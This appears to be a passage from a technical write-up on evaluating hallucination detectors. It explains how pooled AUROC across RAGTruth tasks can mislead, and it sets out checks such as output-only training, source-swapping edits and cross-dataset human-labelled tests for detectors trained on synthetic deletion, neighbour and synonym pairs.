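The rule does well because the pooled AUROC compares examples from different tasks. A detector's AUROC rises whenever it scores a hallucinated business description above a correct summary, even if it cannot find errors within either task. ReDeEP, the best of the three methods on the pooled data, scored 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions in one version. The original *RAGTruth* paper avoids this problem by reporting each task separately.

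Both studies mainly tested detectors that use a language model's internal vectors, so their scores are weak evidence about classifiers trained on deleted spans or synonym pairs. Their controls, however, apply to any detector. The *RAGTruth* shortcut also shows that the source can contain a clue, since business descriptions start from data in a special format, which a classifier could recognise perfectly from the model's vectors.

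### Checks for a detector trained on synthetic pairs

The deletion, neighbour and synonym sets each have only one label, so these checks are useful only on the combined data. The table lists the artefacts each check could reveal.

| Check | Deleted spans | Neighbour pairs | Synonym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the output alone | a style typical of the unedited sentences | stock sentences that are the nearest neighbour of many sources | phrasing typical of machine translation |
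| Train on the source alone | broken grammar where words are missing | topics or styles common in this set | topics or styles common in this set |
| Use only length and word overlap | outputs longer than their sources | less overlap than in synonym pairs | nearly equal length and high overlap |
| Change the source so that the label changes | rejection of a detail that the source now contains | rejection of a familiar sentence that the source now supports | acceptance of a small change whatever it means |
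| Test on human-labelled outputs | false alarms on details stated in other words | false alarms on correct parts of a partly wrong sentence | missed errors that differ from the source by one word |

An output-only test is not enough for span deletion, which edits only the source. A classifier trained only on sources could learn to recognise broken grammar, much as Poliak and colleagues' classifier did with outputs. In a synonym pair, the output may be the machine-translated half of a *ParaNMT-50M* pair, so a detector could learn to treat machine-translated style as a sign of "supported". A source-swapping test would expose this.

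Using a random source is a good first test, but making small edits to the original source is a more demanding one. For a deletion example, the tester can put the missing fact back into the source in different words. If the source now reads that the museum reopened "once two years of renovation were complete", the detector should accept "after a two-year renovation". For a synonym pair, changing "renovation" to "strike" in the source should make "refurbishment" unsupported. Someone has to check the new labels, but a few hundred examples are enough to reveal a large weakness.

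Human-labelled outputs should come from a different collection than the training data, with separate scores for each task, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend. One of their simple probes had an AUROC of 0.795 on *RAGTruth* but 0.514 on answers to questions from another dataset. The outputs should also include correct rewordings. The Sinhala detector's false alarms on words like "stated" can count as correct on its synthetic test, because the same word alignment produced the test labels.
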